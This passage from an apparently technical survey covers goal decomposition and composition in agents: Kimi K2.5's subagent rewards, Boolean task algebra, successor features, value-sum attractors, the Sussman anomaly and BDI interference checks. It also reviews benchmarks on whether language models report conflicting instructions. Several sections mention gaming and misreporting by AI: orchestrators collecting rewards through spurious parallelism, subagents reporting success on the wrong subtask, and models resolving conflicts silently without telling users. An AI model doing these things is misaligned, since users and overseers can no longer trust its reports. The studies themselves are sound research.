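The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Without it, training could end in "serial collapse", where the orchestrator does everything itself. But the orchestrator could also collect this reward by creating many subagents with no useful work, which the report calls spurious parallelism. The second part therefore rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. The third part scores the result of the whole task. During training, the weights on the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero, so only the result of the whole task counts by the end.

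Moonshot also limited the number of critical steps in a run. For each stage, these are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 4, 6 and 20, the stage counts as 21 steps. Splitting the longest subtask between two subagents, at 10 steps each, would reduce this to 11, while adding another subagent with a trivial subtask would not reduce it.

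The report compares K2.5 with and without subagents on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Single agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, difficult web research | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, collecting many facts | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal test of large tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the version with subagents also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. However, a single agent scored 74.9 on BrowseComp when it discarded its history as its context filled up. Much of the gain on BrowseComp may therefore come from keeping each model's context short, which the report describes as a benefit of subagents. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the public material is not detailed enough to reproduce the training.

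K2.5 did less well in an independent test, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which ten models directed subagents on 400 problems of eight kinds. K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Averaged over the eight kinds, K2.5 scored 32.8, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4, the best orchestrator. K2.5 did relatively well at finding the causes of computer failures and at a treasure hunt, but scored only 12.1 on wide search.

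These scores are not comparable with Moonshot's. Gao and colleagues did not let the main model use tools, hid part of the task's context from it, and drew the subagents from a shared pool of other models. Moonshot's trained orchestrator can use tools and directs subagents from its own model family. Still, the test suggests that skill at running many subagents does not carry over fully to a different setup.

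A language model graded how well each orchestrator split tasks, assigned the parts to subagents and merged their results. Across models, the grades for merging were consistently the lowest.

### Where decompositions break

Any of these methods can fail if a prerequisite is missing. If the programmer forgets that the storeroom key works only after staff switch off the alarm, both a BDI agent and an HTN planner will send the robot to the door too early. A language model may supply the missing step from general knowledge, or it may make the same mistake. Leung and colleagues warn that a model prone to ordering errors may put those errors into the goal graph that is meant to prevent them. Software that strictly enforces the graph would then make the agent follow the wrong order.

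A subtask can also pass its own check without helping the whole task. A subagent told to fetch "a storeroom key" might return with the key to a different storeroom and report success, leaving the door locked. Similarly, K2.5's orchestrator can earn the reward for finished subtasks without having split the task sensibly, which is one reason to let that reward fade. Checking the result in the world, here by trying the key in the lock, is safer than accepting a report. Leung and colleagues consider a goal that the model wrongly marks as achieved the most dangerous failure of their method, because the record of its reasoning still looks orderly.

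A plan that never changes can also make an easy task harder. In PlanAhead, the planner sees only the first page, so it must guess what later pages contain. On the 14 easy tasks, executors sometimes failed because they searched for the exact words or sections in the plan. With Qwen as both planner and executor, the executor solved only 12 of these tasks using narrative plans, although the agent without plans had solved all 14 every time.

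Replanning helps only if the agent keeps an accurate record of what it has already done. One agent that replanned at every step had to cut a product's price by 10 percent. It entered the correct price but did not save it, then kept lowering the price until it ran out of steps. Another had to find the walking time between two universities. Its updated plan treated the "Go" button as already clicked, so the agent waited for directions it had never requested.

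## Combining several learned goals in one policy

A plan such as "fetch the key, then open the storeroom" combines goals in sequence, so the agent pursues one at a time. Goals can also apply at the same time. The delivery robot's owner may want the parcel on a desk that is both on the ground floor and by a window, or want the robot to collect letters while it delivers parcels. If the robot has learned each goal separately, it can sometimes work out how to pursue them together without more training, depending on what its value functions record and whether the goals are compatible.

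### "And", "or" and "not" for end states

*A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) describes conditions under which such combinations are exactly right. An ordinary value function for "reach a ground-floor desk" records only the value of the best available desk. The paper's extended value function Q(s, g, a) separately estimates, for each possible end state g, the total reward for taking action a in state s and then finishing at g as efficiently as possible. During training, finishing anywhere other than g brings a large penalty, so the agent also learns how to reach end states that the task does not reward.

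For two tasks with extended values Q₁ and Q₂, the combinations are

Q_or(s, g, a) = max{Q₁(s, g, a), Q₂(s, g, a)}

Q_and(s, g, a) = min{Q₁(s, g, a), Q₂(s, g, a)}

Q_not(s, g, a) = Q_upper(s, g, a) + Q_lower(s, g, a) − Q₁(s, g, a)

Q_upper is the value function for a task in which every end state is good, and Q_lower is the value function for a task in which every end state is bad. The agent compares the values of each action across all end states and picks the action with the highest single value.

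Suppose the robot is at a junction of four corridors, each leading to one desk. Desks A and B are on the ground floor, and ramps lead up to C and D. Desks B and C are by a window. The robot scores 0.9 for finishing at a good desk and 0.1 for finishing at a bad one, and it loses 0.01 for each step. The table shows the values for heading straight to each desk.

| Desk | Steps | Ground floor | By a window | Both (minimum) | Either (maximum) | Not ground floor |
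|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, west | 5 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| B, north | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| C, east | 5 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| D, south | 12 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.78 |

The minimum is high only for B, the one desk that meets both conditions, so the robot goes north.

Ordinary value functions fail here. For the ground-floor task, going west is worth 0.85 because it leads to A. Every other direction is worth 0.83, because the robot could still turn back to A and lose only two steps. For the window task, going east is worth 0.85 and every other direction 0.83. The minimum of the two values is therefore 0.83 in all four directions, which doesn't guide the robot to B. If the robot stepped north anyway, turning back would have the highest minimum. This happens because each value function reflects only the nearest desk that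 satisfies its own task, and B, which satisfies both, is not the nearest for either.

This "and" requires a single end state that satisfies both tasks, rather than one task done after the other. If the owner wants one parcel on A and another on C, no single desk is right for both deliveries. Every desk would score badly under the minimum, and the robot would stop at A or C only because they are nearest. To follow a sequence such as "A, then C", the robot needs a memory of what it has done, such as the automata used for temporal-logic tasks.

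The formulas work because the best route to a desk is the same in every task, and only the final score differs. This requires several assumptions:

- The tasks share the same states, actions and transitions, and nothing happens by chance.
- Rewards differ between tasks only at the end states, so a step costs the same in all of them.
- Each end state has one of two possible scores.

Only the full laws of Boolean logic require the restriction to two scores. If a desk scored 0.5 on a task, "not" would also give it 0.5, so the desk would partly satisfy both the task and its opposite. The rule about end states is a more serious limit because it excludes the battery rule, which concerns what happens on the way to the desk.

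### From a set of base tasks to a set of goals

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method in a grid of four rooms with one goal in each. The agent trained on two tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. Combining what it learned gave solutions to all 16 tasks that can be defined by marking each room good or bad. One was to reach the room that was not at the top or on the left, which neither training task had rewarded. In a version with 40 goals, the agent needed 7 base tasks, while an earlier method that could only combine tasks with "or" needed 40. Extended values took more training than ordinary ones because the agent had to learn about every goal.

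The researchers also used a video game in which the agent sees an image and collects coloured shapes. After training on "collect blue objects" and "collect squares", the agent could collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both. In further tests, the researchers broke some of the assumptions, for example by sometimes moving the agent in the wrong direction. The combined policies remained optimal or close to it in most cases.

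*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) simplifies the method by formalizing an observation from 2022 that the extended values for any one goal can take only two forms. In the example, a desk's value is 0.9 minus the penalty for getting there if the desk is good, and 0.1 minus the same penalty if it is bad. The agent therefore needs only two extended value functions, one for the task in which every desk is good and one for the task in which every desk is bad.

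The agent then applies logic to lists of desks instead of values. The ground-floor desks are {A, B} and the window desks are {B, C}, so only B is in both groups. The agent takes the values for B from the "all good" function and those for the other desks from the "all bad" function. With 16 goals, the agent needs two value functions instead of six. Final performance was the same in the grid of rooms and about the same in the video game, with less training in total.

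This result also suggests that the algebra is more a way of choosing goals than of blending skills. The agent has learned to reach each desk, much like a goal-conditioned policy, and the logical expression only determines which desks count as good.

Chance events can make goals depend on each other. Suppose reaching a good desk gives a reward of 1 and reaching a bad one gives 0, and the robot can choose between two lifts. The first always goes to desk A and reduces the reward by 0.5. The second goes to desk A or B with equal probability and reduces the reward by 0.125. If both desks are good, the second lift is better because it yields 0.875 instead of 0.5. But arriving at B counts as a failure in the extended value for A, and arriving at A counts as a failure in the extended value for B, so the combined policy picks the first lift. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof extend this idea to an environment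 with a different best action for every non-empty set of good goals. With four desks, there are 15 such sets. No method that combines values for a small number of policies can be optimal in every environment of this kind.

In another test, moves through 16 rooms sometimes went in the wrong direction. Both methods were close to optimal when this was rare and did worse as it became more common. The original method's performance fell faster, possibly because each logical operation passes on errors from the learned values.

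### Reusing policies when the reward changes

Many goals concern what an agent collects or uses up along the way. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, handle such goals by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w

For the robot, the features φ could be the number of parcels delivered and the number of letters collected in a step. The weights w say how much each is worth. For each policy π it already has, the agent learns successor features, which are the discounted totals of φ it can expect if it takes action a and then follows π:

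ψπ(s, a) = Eπ[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The policy's value for any new weights is then

Qπ(s, a) = ψπ(s, a)·w

so the agent can evaluate an old policy on a new task with one multiplication per feature. To choose an action, it uses generalised policy improvement (GPI), which considers all its policies and picks the action with the highest value under any of them:

π_new(s) = argmax_a max_i ψπᵢ(s, a)·w

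Suppose the robot has one policy for delivering parcels and another for collecting letters. Its owner now values both equally, with a weight of 0.5 each:

| Policy followed afterwards | First action | Expected parcels | Expected letters | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | Left | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Parcels | Right | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Letters | Left | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Letters | Right | 2 | 6 | 4.0 |

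The robot goes right. If the owner changed the weights to 1 for parcels and 0.2 for letters, going left under the parcel policy would have the highest value, 5.2. The robot repeats the comparison after every step, so it can do better than either policy alone. For example, it might follow the letter policy until most letters are gone and then switch to the parcel policy.

Barreto and colleagues proved that the new policy is at least as good as the best old one from every state, apart from a loss caused by errors in the estimates:

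Q_new(s, a) ≥ max_i Qπᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in any estimated value. If ε is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 2, which is half the value of the best action in the example.

Even with exact values, the new policy may not be optimal. The *option keyboard*, a 2019 extension, trains another policy to choose different weights in different states. The robot could then favour letters near the mail room and parcels elsewhere, even though the task values both equally. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding a set of base policies that, together with the weight-choosing policy, can optimally solve every task with a reward of this form. GPI alone may need a set that grows exponentially with the number of features. The new method needs a smaller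 set, but it moves work into training.

A weighted sum is also a poor way to express "and". Averaging the rewards of the two desk tasks gives 0.9 for B, 0.5 for A and C, and 0.1 for D. The robot would still choose B in the example, but if B were more than 45 steps away, A or C would have a higher value. A designer can add a feature for "ground floor and window" only if they foresee the need for it. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asked which features work best when the future reward may not be a weighted sum of them. The same features were best for three broad families of random tasks, assuming the agent stays close to a reference policy.

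### Stuck between two goals

A simpler way to combine goals is to add or average their values and choose the action with the highest total. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, showed how this can leave an agent unable to reach either goal. Suppose the robot stands between two doors. Going through either one earns 1 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each door's value function gives waiting a value of 0.9, because the robot could go through that door on the next step. The totals are 1 for going through either door and 1.8 for waiting, so the robot waits, and it keeps waiting because the totals are the same at every step.

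The total for waiting is too high because each value function is calculated as if the robot will pursue that function's goal from the next step on, and the robot cannot pursue both. Unequal rewards do not necessarily fix this. If the right door earned only 0.8, the total for waiting would be 1.62, still more than 1. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor.

Attractors can appear even when the agent could achieve all its goals one after another. In another of their examples, three pieces of fruit are each two steps away in different directions, and the fourth direction is a wall. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent away from the other two. With discount factor γ, the total value is γ + 2γ³ for moving towards any fruit and 3γ² for bumping into the wall. When γ is 0.9, these are about 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent keeps bumping into the wall. This happens for every γ between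 0.5 and 1.

Averaging the policies' action probabilities has a different effect from averaging their values. Suppose one policy goes left with a probability of 80 percent, waits with 19 percent and goes right with 1 percent, while the other has left and right swapped. Averaging the probabilities gives about 40 percent for each direction, so the robot usually moves but may keep changing direction. If each policy's probability of choosing an action increases exponentially with the action's value, averaging the values is equivalent to multiplying the two policies' probabilities for each action, taking the square root and rescaling. This gives 52 percent for waiting and 24 percent for each direction. Multiplication favours actions that are reasonably likely under both policies, which is useful only if those actions lead to good outcomes.

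Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, compared averaged values with GPI on a small grid where the agent moves diagonally. Each combined task gave two goals equal weight:

| Goals | Best behaviour | Averaged values | GPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | Commit to one side | Fails to commit | Works well |
| Left and up | Go to the upper left | Works well | Often misses the chance to do both |
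| Two separate rewards of 1, or 0.75 for both in one place | Go where both rewards are available | Does poorly | Does poorly |

Averaging overestimates what the agent can earn because it counts the full value of both goals, while GPI underestimates it because its estimates are based on following a single old policy from the next step on. In the last task, each old policy goes to its own reward of 1, which is worth only 0.5 in the combined task. Neither goes to the place worth 0.75, where the agent would get 0.75 for each goal.

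Their remedy is to subtract a learned correction from the average:

Q(s, a) = bQ₁(s, a) + (1 − b)Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a)

Here b is the weight on the first goal, and C is large when the two policies will later disagree about what to do. The agent can learn C from the experience it used to learn the two policies, without practising the combined task. If all the estimates are exact, the corrected values are optimal for policies trained with a bonus for randomness. In simulations, the corrected agent found the shared reward when controlling a moving point, a robot arm and a four-legged ant. GPI did about as well with the ant, but with the arm it usually went to one of the separate targets instead. The correction becomes much harder to learn when there are more than two goals.

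Laroche and colleagues discuss other ways to remove attractors. Lowering the discount factor works in some environments, but their general guarantee for four reversible actions requires a discount factor of at most one third, which makes the agent extremely short-sighted. Another option is to compute each value function as if all later actions were random. This removes attractors but makes the agent too cautious near danger. In a Pac-Man-like game, such an agent failed to collect fruit efficiently near the ghosts.

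The preferred solution is to have each value function predict the rewards for its own goal under the combined policy that the agent will follow. In the door example, waiting forever is then predicted to earn nothing, so going through a door is better. This approach scored well in the game and coped with noise, but it requires training on the combination of goals.

### Combining skills in robots

Successor features have led to larger systems that learn general features from data without rewards. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses one such method, forward-backward representations, to train a single policy for a humanoid robot. One part of the model predicts which states will follow under different behaviours, and another turns a new reward function into a code that the policy takes as input. People can also specify a target pose or a motion to imitate. The policy worked on a real Unitree G1 robot without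 retraining for each task. A designer can combine two goals by writing a single reward that covers both, but the policy may not have learned a behaviour that achieves them together.

Many recent robot policies are diffusion models that generate actions. At each step of removing noise, the network outputs a score, the direction in which to change the actions. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compose Your Policies!*, combine two trained policies by averaging their scores:

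s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Two policies can be mixed by trying several weights on the robot and keeping the one with the highest success rate. Over six simulated two-armed tasks, a policy that used camera images succeeded 46 percent of the time, one that used 3D point clouds 65 percent, and a mixture of the two 70 percent. On a real robot, the mixture placed bottles correctly in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 and 11 for the separate policies. With so few attempts, the gain over the better policy could be due to chance. Mixing also fails to help when both policies are weak. On a task of placing two shoes, the separate policies succeeded 8 and 23 percent of the time, and the best mixture 20 percent.

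In these experiments, both policies pursued the same goal, so averaging could cancel their errors. If instead one policy tried to put a cup on the left shelf and the other on the right, the average could aim between the shelves. Cao and colleagues also tried versions of "and" and "or" for diffusion policies. One pair of policies averaged 39 and 30 percent separately, but 65 percent when combined with "and" and 64 percent with "or". The similar results suggest that the benefit came from combining two imperfect policies for the same task, not from the logical meaning of the operators.

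*Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) comes closer to combining different requirements. It trains one network on separate named factors of a task, sometimes leaving a factor out, and adds up their contributions to the score. The network can then handle factor combinations that were absent from training. This differs from joining two finished policies because the network is trained from the start to keep the factors separable.

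Learned parts of a policy may duplicate each other unless training pushes them to differ. *Learning to Be Different* (2026) trained a diffusion model with two parts to move a point to a target on a plane. Both parts learned to point straight at the target, so adding them counted the same information twice. With a penalty for similarity, one part learned to move the point up and down and the other left and right. In a three-dimensional task, applying a learned one-dimensional skill along each axis raised success from 0 to 99 percent. A real robot's movements are harder to separate because its joints affect each other.

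Some systems still need a little training to combine skills. *Abstracting Robot Manipulation Skills via Mixture-of-Experts Diffusion Policies* (2026) reuses left-hand and right-hand skills in two new tasks by retraining only the router, the component that decides which skills to activate.

Combining skills in sequence avoids blending actions, but it requires a way to determine when each skill applies. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026), each learned skill also predicts facts about its outcome, and a standard planner can use these facts to chain skills for a new goal. In one test, somebody closed a door while the robot was aligning a block. The system detected that its plan no longer applied, and the planner put "open the door" before "align the block".

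## Detecting conflicts between goals

The robot that waited forever between two doors had goals it could not achieve together, but it did not detect the conflict. Each value function favoured a different door, and the robot used only their sum. An agent that detects a conflict before acting can look for another plan or ask its owner which goal matters more.

### Three kinds of conflict

Goals can get in each other's way for different reasons:

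- Their outcomes may be incompatible. The same parcel cannot be on desk A and desk B at noon.
- Together they may need more of a resource than the agent has. Battery charge is a consumable resource, which is gone once the robot has used it. A lift is reusable, so two goals that need it may only have to take turns.
- The actions for one goal may undo a condition that another goal needs. A Mars rover has to stay where it is until it has taken a soil sample, but a second goal may send it elsewhere.

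Whether two outcomes are compatible can depend on timing. In temporal logic, F means "eventually" and G means "always". The goals "F parcel on A" and "F parcel on B" are compatible because the robot could deliver the parcel to A and later move it to B. "F G parcel on A" conflicts with "F G parcel on B" because each requires the parcel to eventually stay at a different location permanently.

A program can check its goals for conflicts only if it stores what those goals require. In *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, Winikoff (2011) pointed out that Jason, JACK and many other BDI platforms did not try to detect conflicts between goals.

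### Two achievable goals that undo each other

Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, examined a puzzle from Gerald Sussman's work on a planning program called HACKER. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goals are to have A on B and B on C. A block can move only when nothing is on top of it. A tower with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom satisfies both goals, but achieving them one after the other fails in either order:

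| | Start with "A on B" | Start with "B on C" |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve the first goal | Take C off A, then put A on B | Put B on C, which is still on A |
| Turn to the second goal | B has to move, but A is on top of it | A has to move, but C and B are on top of it |
| Result | Taking A off B undoes the first goal | Clearing A takes B off C and undoes the first goal |

The best plan is to take C off A, put B on C, and then put A on B. It starts on the first goal, completes the second, and returns to the first.

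STRIPS, a planner from 1971, relied on the assumption that it could achieve goals in sequence. It did not detect that it had undone the goal "A on B", so it put A on B twice and used five actions instead of three. HACKER stored the goals it had achieved and checked for actions that would undo them. It detected the conflict and tried the other order, but that order also caused a conflict, so it allowed the violation and produced the same five actions.

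Tate's program, INTERPLAN, used the violations to find a better plan. A goal's "holding period" is Tate's term for the time it must stay true once achieved. When clearing A broke the holding period of "B on C", INTERPLAN moved the subgoal "A is clear" before "B on C" and found the three-action plan.

With blocks, undoing a goal takes only a few extra moves. Other mistakes are permanent. If a computer has to swap the values in two registers and copies the first value into the second register, it destroys the value that was supposed to go into the first.

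### Guarding the conditions that a goal needs

*Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) develops a form of protection for BDI agents that uses summaries attached to the goal-plan tree.

Suppose the delivery robot has picked up the storeroom key and now needs to recharge. To use charger 1, it must put down the key and plug in a cable. Charger 2 works through a plate in the floor, so the robot can keep hold of the key. The method would work as follows:

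1. Each plan has a list of the conditions it needs and the effects it has.
2. The program passes these lists up the tree. If every plan for a goal involves a condition or an effect, it is definite for that goal. If only some plans do, it is potential.
3. As the agent acts, the program guards the conditions that must persist. It guards "holding the key" from the moment the robot picks up the key until it has unlocked the storeroom.
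4. Before starting a step, the program compares the step's effects with the guarded conditions, and delays the step if it would break one of them.
5. Once the storeroom is open, the program stops guarding the key, and any step it delayed for that reason can go ahead.

The summary for the goal "recharge" combines the two plans:

| Effect | Charger 1 | Charger 2 | Summary for "recharge" |
|---|---|---|---|
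| Battery charged | Yes | Yes | Definite |
| Key put down | Yes | No | Potential |

Because putting down the key is only a potential effect, the robot can recharge straight away at charger 2. If the program had already chosen charger 1, it would delay docking until the storeroom was open. If charger 2 were out of order, putting down the key would become a definite effect, and before choosing a plan, the program would detect that recharging had to wait.

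Waiting is safe only if the robot can reach the storeroom and then the charger without breaking the battery rule. Otherwise, the delay replaces one conflict with another. The method also depends on complete lists. If nobody recorded that charger 1 requires a free gripper, the program will not detect the conflict.

Summaries can also include amounts. *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) records the least and the most of each resource that a goal could use. The delivery in the earlier example uses 26 percent of the battery if the robot goes to the porter and 32 percent if it fetches the key. If a patrol uses 10 percent, the two goals together use 36 to 42 percent. A robot with 60 percent charge has 40 percent available, so it can do both only if it goes to the porter. With 50 percent charge, it cannot do both without recharging.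 Winikoff's framework recalculates such estimates as the agent's beliefs change, for example when a rover finds a shorter route.

Shaw and colleagues tested an agent with 30 goals and five consumable resources. The agent checked whether it had enough resources to complete a goal before starting it, and achieved every goal it started. A comparison agent started every goal and usually achieved only a few, unless resources were plentiful. When resources were less plentiful, the agent that checked first achieved 36 to 96 percent more goals in about the same time. It also tended to choose plans with fewer steps, which helped offset the time it spent checking.

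Shaw and colleagues used Petri nets, diagrams that model processes running side by side, and kept summaries to a minimum, so these figures do not show how much computing resources the 2003 method needs. They objected that the amount of information in summaries could grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Adding a fifth level of goals to the earlier 170-plan tree would bring it to 682 plans. If each plan has a unique effect, the summary at the top needs an entry for every plan.

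The underlying problem is hard even without summaries. Shaw and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an agent can achieve all its top-level goals with the plans and resources it has, so no known method can decide this quickly for every large tree. Checking only the next step takes much less computation, but the agent may then protect every condition and still reach a point where all its remaining steps have to wait for each other.

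### Sets of goals that cannot all be met

A planner can also look for sets of goals that no plan can achieve together. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that the agent cannot all achieve, although it could achieve the rest if it dropped any one.

A minimal unsolvable subset may contain more than two goals. Suppose a robot has 40 percent charge and three errands that use 15 percent each. Any two need 30 percent, so comparing the errands in pairs reveals no conflict. All three need 45 percent, so together they form a minimal unsolvable subset.

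A minimal correction set is a group of goals that the agent can drop to make the rest achievable, where dropping only part of the group would not be enough. It must include at least one goal from every unsolvable subset. If cooking dinner and shopping each conflict with a sports match, a parent can drop either the match alone or both cooking and shopping.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains these sets in conversation. If a user asks how to find time to cook dinner, a language model translates the question into a formal query. Planning algorithms then compute the conflicts and corrections, and a language model turns the result into an answer such as "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

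The researchers asked 131 people to choose among 19 goals for a family's afternoon, each worth a number of points. The goals had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. People who used the conversational system scored an average of 20.8 out of 27, compared with 20.5 for people who chose from fixed questions and received template answers. The difference was not statistically significant, but people rated the conversational explanations as more helpful. The system correctly interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions. The researchers did not measure whether its final answers described the conflicts accurately.

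The number of sets of either kind can grow exponentially as goals are added, and the sets are only as reliable as the planner's model of the world. They also leave out the kind of conflict that guards detect. The two block-stacking goals do not form an unsolvable subset, because one plan can achieve both. Neither do carrying the key and recharging, as long as charger 2 works. In both cases, an agent can still choose plans that interfere with each other.

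### What separate values reveal

A model-free policy has no lists of conditions to compare, but its designer can record the reward for each goal separately and train a separate value function for each. If Q₁ and Q₂ give the expected delivery and battery rewards under the same policy, the value of the summed reward is

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)

The sum can be the same in two situations that differ in an important way. In the example below, the robot can go east to the desk or west to a dock. In the first situation, another dock is next to the desk.

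| Situation | Action | Delivery value | Battery value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docks in both directions | East | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| | West | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Dock only in the west | East | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| | West | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The robot goes east both times. In the first situation, east is the best action for both goals. In the second, going east costs the battery goal 0.5 compared with its own best action. A designer can calculate this loss for each goal i:

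lossᵢ(a) = max Qᵢ(s, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)

where the maximum is over all actions a′. If every action has a loss for at least one goal, the goals disagree about what to do next. An agent trained only on the summed reward has learned 1.2 and 0.8 and cannot recover the separate figures. VADAR's critic already learns separate values for subgoals, so a designer could look for disagreements there before the program adds the values up.

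Goals that call for different next actions do not always conflict. If an action that serves one goal appears to reduce the expected reward for another, a small loss may come from estimation errors, and the size of any loss depends on how the designer scaled each reward. The goals may also differ only in which should be pursued first. For example, a robot that has to collect letters in the west and reach a desk in the east may have plenty of time to do both.

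Goals can also conflict when their value functions favour the same action. Suppose the robot has enough charge for only two of its three errands, and each errand's value function assumes that the robot will pursue only that errand. All three errands look achievable, and all three value functions may favour leaving the lobby by the same door. The designer can check for such a conflict by comparing each goal's value when the robot pursues it alone with its value under the combined policy. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 may indicate a conflict, but it could also mean that the combined policy is badly trained.

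Goals can also conflict during training. A goal's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's weights would most improve performance on that goal. If the dot product of two goals' gradients is negative, a small step along either gradient worsens performance on the other goal. For example, the gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1) conflict because their dot product is (2 × −1) + (1 × 1) = −1.

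Training on two goals can push the same weight in opposite directions even if the goals never conflict in the world. Suppose increasing one weight makes a delivery robot turn left more often at junctions. If first-floor deliveries require a left turn and second-floor deliveries require a right turn, training on the first floor will increase the weight and training on the second will decrease it. The goals don't conflict in the world because no run involves both floors, and the opposition may disappear if the network also receives the floor number.

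Real conflicts do not always show up in the gradients either. Early in training, learning not to bump into walls may help the robot with both the delivery and battery goals, so their gradients agree. Once training reaches the best compromise for the summed reward, the gradients cancel out, so they point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. This happens whether the world or the network's limits forced the compromise. Gradients also describe changes to the weights, so they do not show whether a trained robot's current goals are compatible when it reaches a junction.

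### Whether language models notice and report conflicts

A language model may detect a conflict between its instructions without mentioning it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing requests with contradictory requirements, such as an email of exactly five sentences that also had to have at least ten. When asked whether a request contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 91.5 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 percent, compared with 49.4 percent for random guessing. When given the requests without that question, Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user in 45 percent of cases, more often than any other model tested. GPT-4o answered without mentioning a conflict in 97.5 percent of cases with one or two conflicts.

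A prompt that told the models to check for conflicts first made them ask for clarification much more often, but also caused false alarms. With this prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96 percent of requests with one conflict and on 40 percent of requests with none.

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in five small to mid-sized models. The researchers assigned each model two opposing roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse, and gave it ordinary tasks, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on horse races. Half of the replies mentioned no tension between the roles, 43 percent mentioned one, and 7 percent stated that the model could not fully satisfy both. When the researchers asked directly whether the roles were compatible, 96 percent of replies raised the conflict. But all eight pairs of roles conflicted, so a model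 that always reported a tension would have scored 100 percent.

Coding agents have not consistently reported conflicts between goals. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, created 40 projects in which an instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs. Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, did so in 2 of 80. After the researchers added a sentence telling the agents which source to follow and to report inconsistencies, both reported conflicts in every run.

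*FCP* (2026) describes ten coding tasks, each with one planted conflict. Three Claude models named the conflict in their summaries in 25 of 30 cases. For nine of the tasks, the paper also compared how the models handled the conflict, and all three made the same choice each time. Comparing their programs would therefore not have revealed that the instructions allowed another choice.

Models reported conflicts least often in the largest of these tests. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models short, incompatible instructions, such as to use two different naming styles for the same data fields.

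| Test | Conflict | Reported when asked directly | Reported during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Requirements in one request | F1 of 87.3% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 45% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
| Lee and colleagues | Two assigned roles | 96% | 50% |
| Xu and Wu | Instruction file and code | Not tested | 99% (Claude Code), 2.5% (Codex CLI) |
| *FCP* | Planted in a coding task | 90% (Claude Opus, without tools) | 83% |
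| Laddha and colleagues | Short, mutually exclusive instructions | Not tested | 0.1–2.9% for pairs of instructions |

The figures in the last row are low partly because Laddha and colleagues searched the answers for fixed phrases and counted only replies that followed one of the instructions. This excluded replies that asked a question instead of acting. But the gap between Claude Code and Codex CLI appeared on the same projects, so the choice of agent matters. The kind of conflict matters too. In *KC-Bench* (2026), which tests conflicts between instructions, a model's own knowledge and new evidence, none of nine models did consistently well across all areas.

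Probes might reveal conflicts that a model notices but does not report. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) trained probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B would follow. The best probe was 97 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and how the instructions were presented. This shows that the activations contain information about which instruction the model will follow, but it does not show that the model has recognized a conflict. To test for recognition, researchers would have to train a probe to distinguish conflicting instructions from compatible ones.

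An agent's own actions can create conflicts that may not be visible in its instructions. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests on real software projects. Each request started a new conversation but kept the code from the previous one. In 23 to 43 percent of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while working on a later request, and the test usually belonged to one of its own earlier requests. The original developers' code passed every test, so the requests were compatible, like the goals in the block puzzle.

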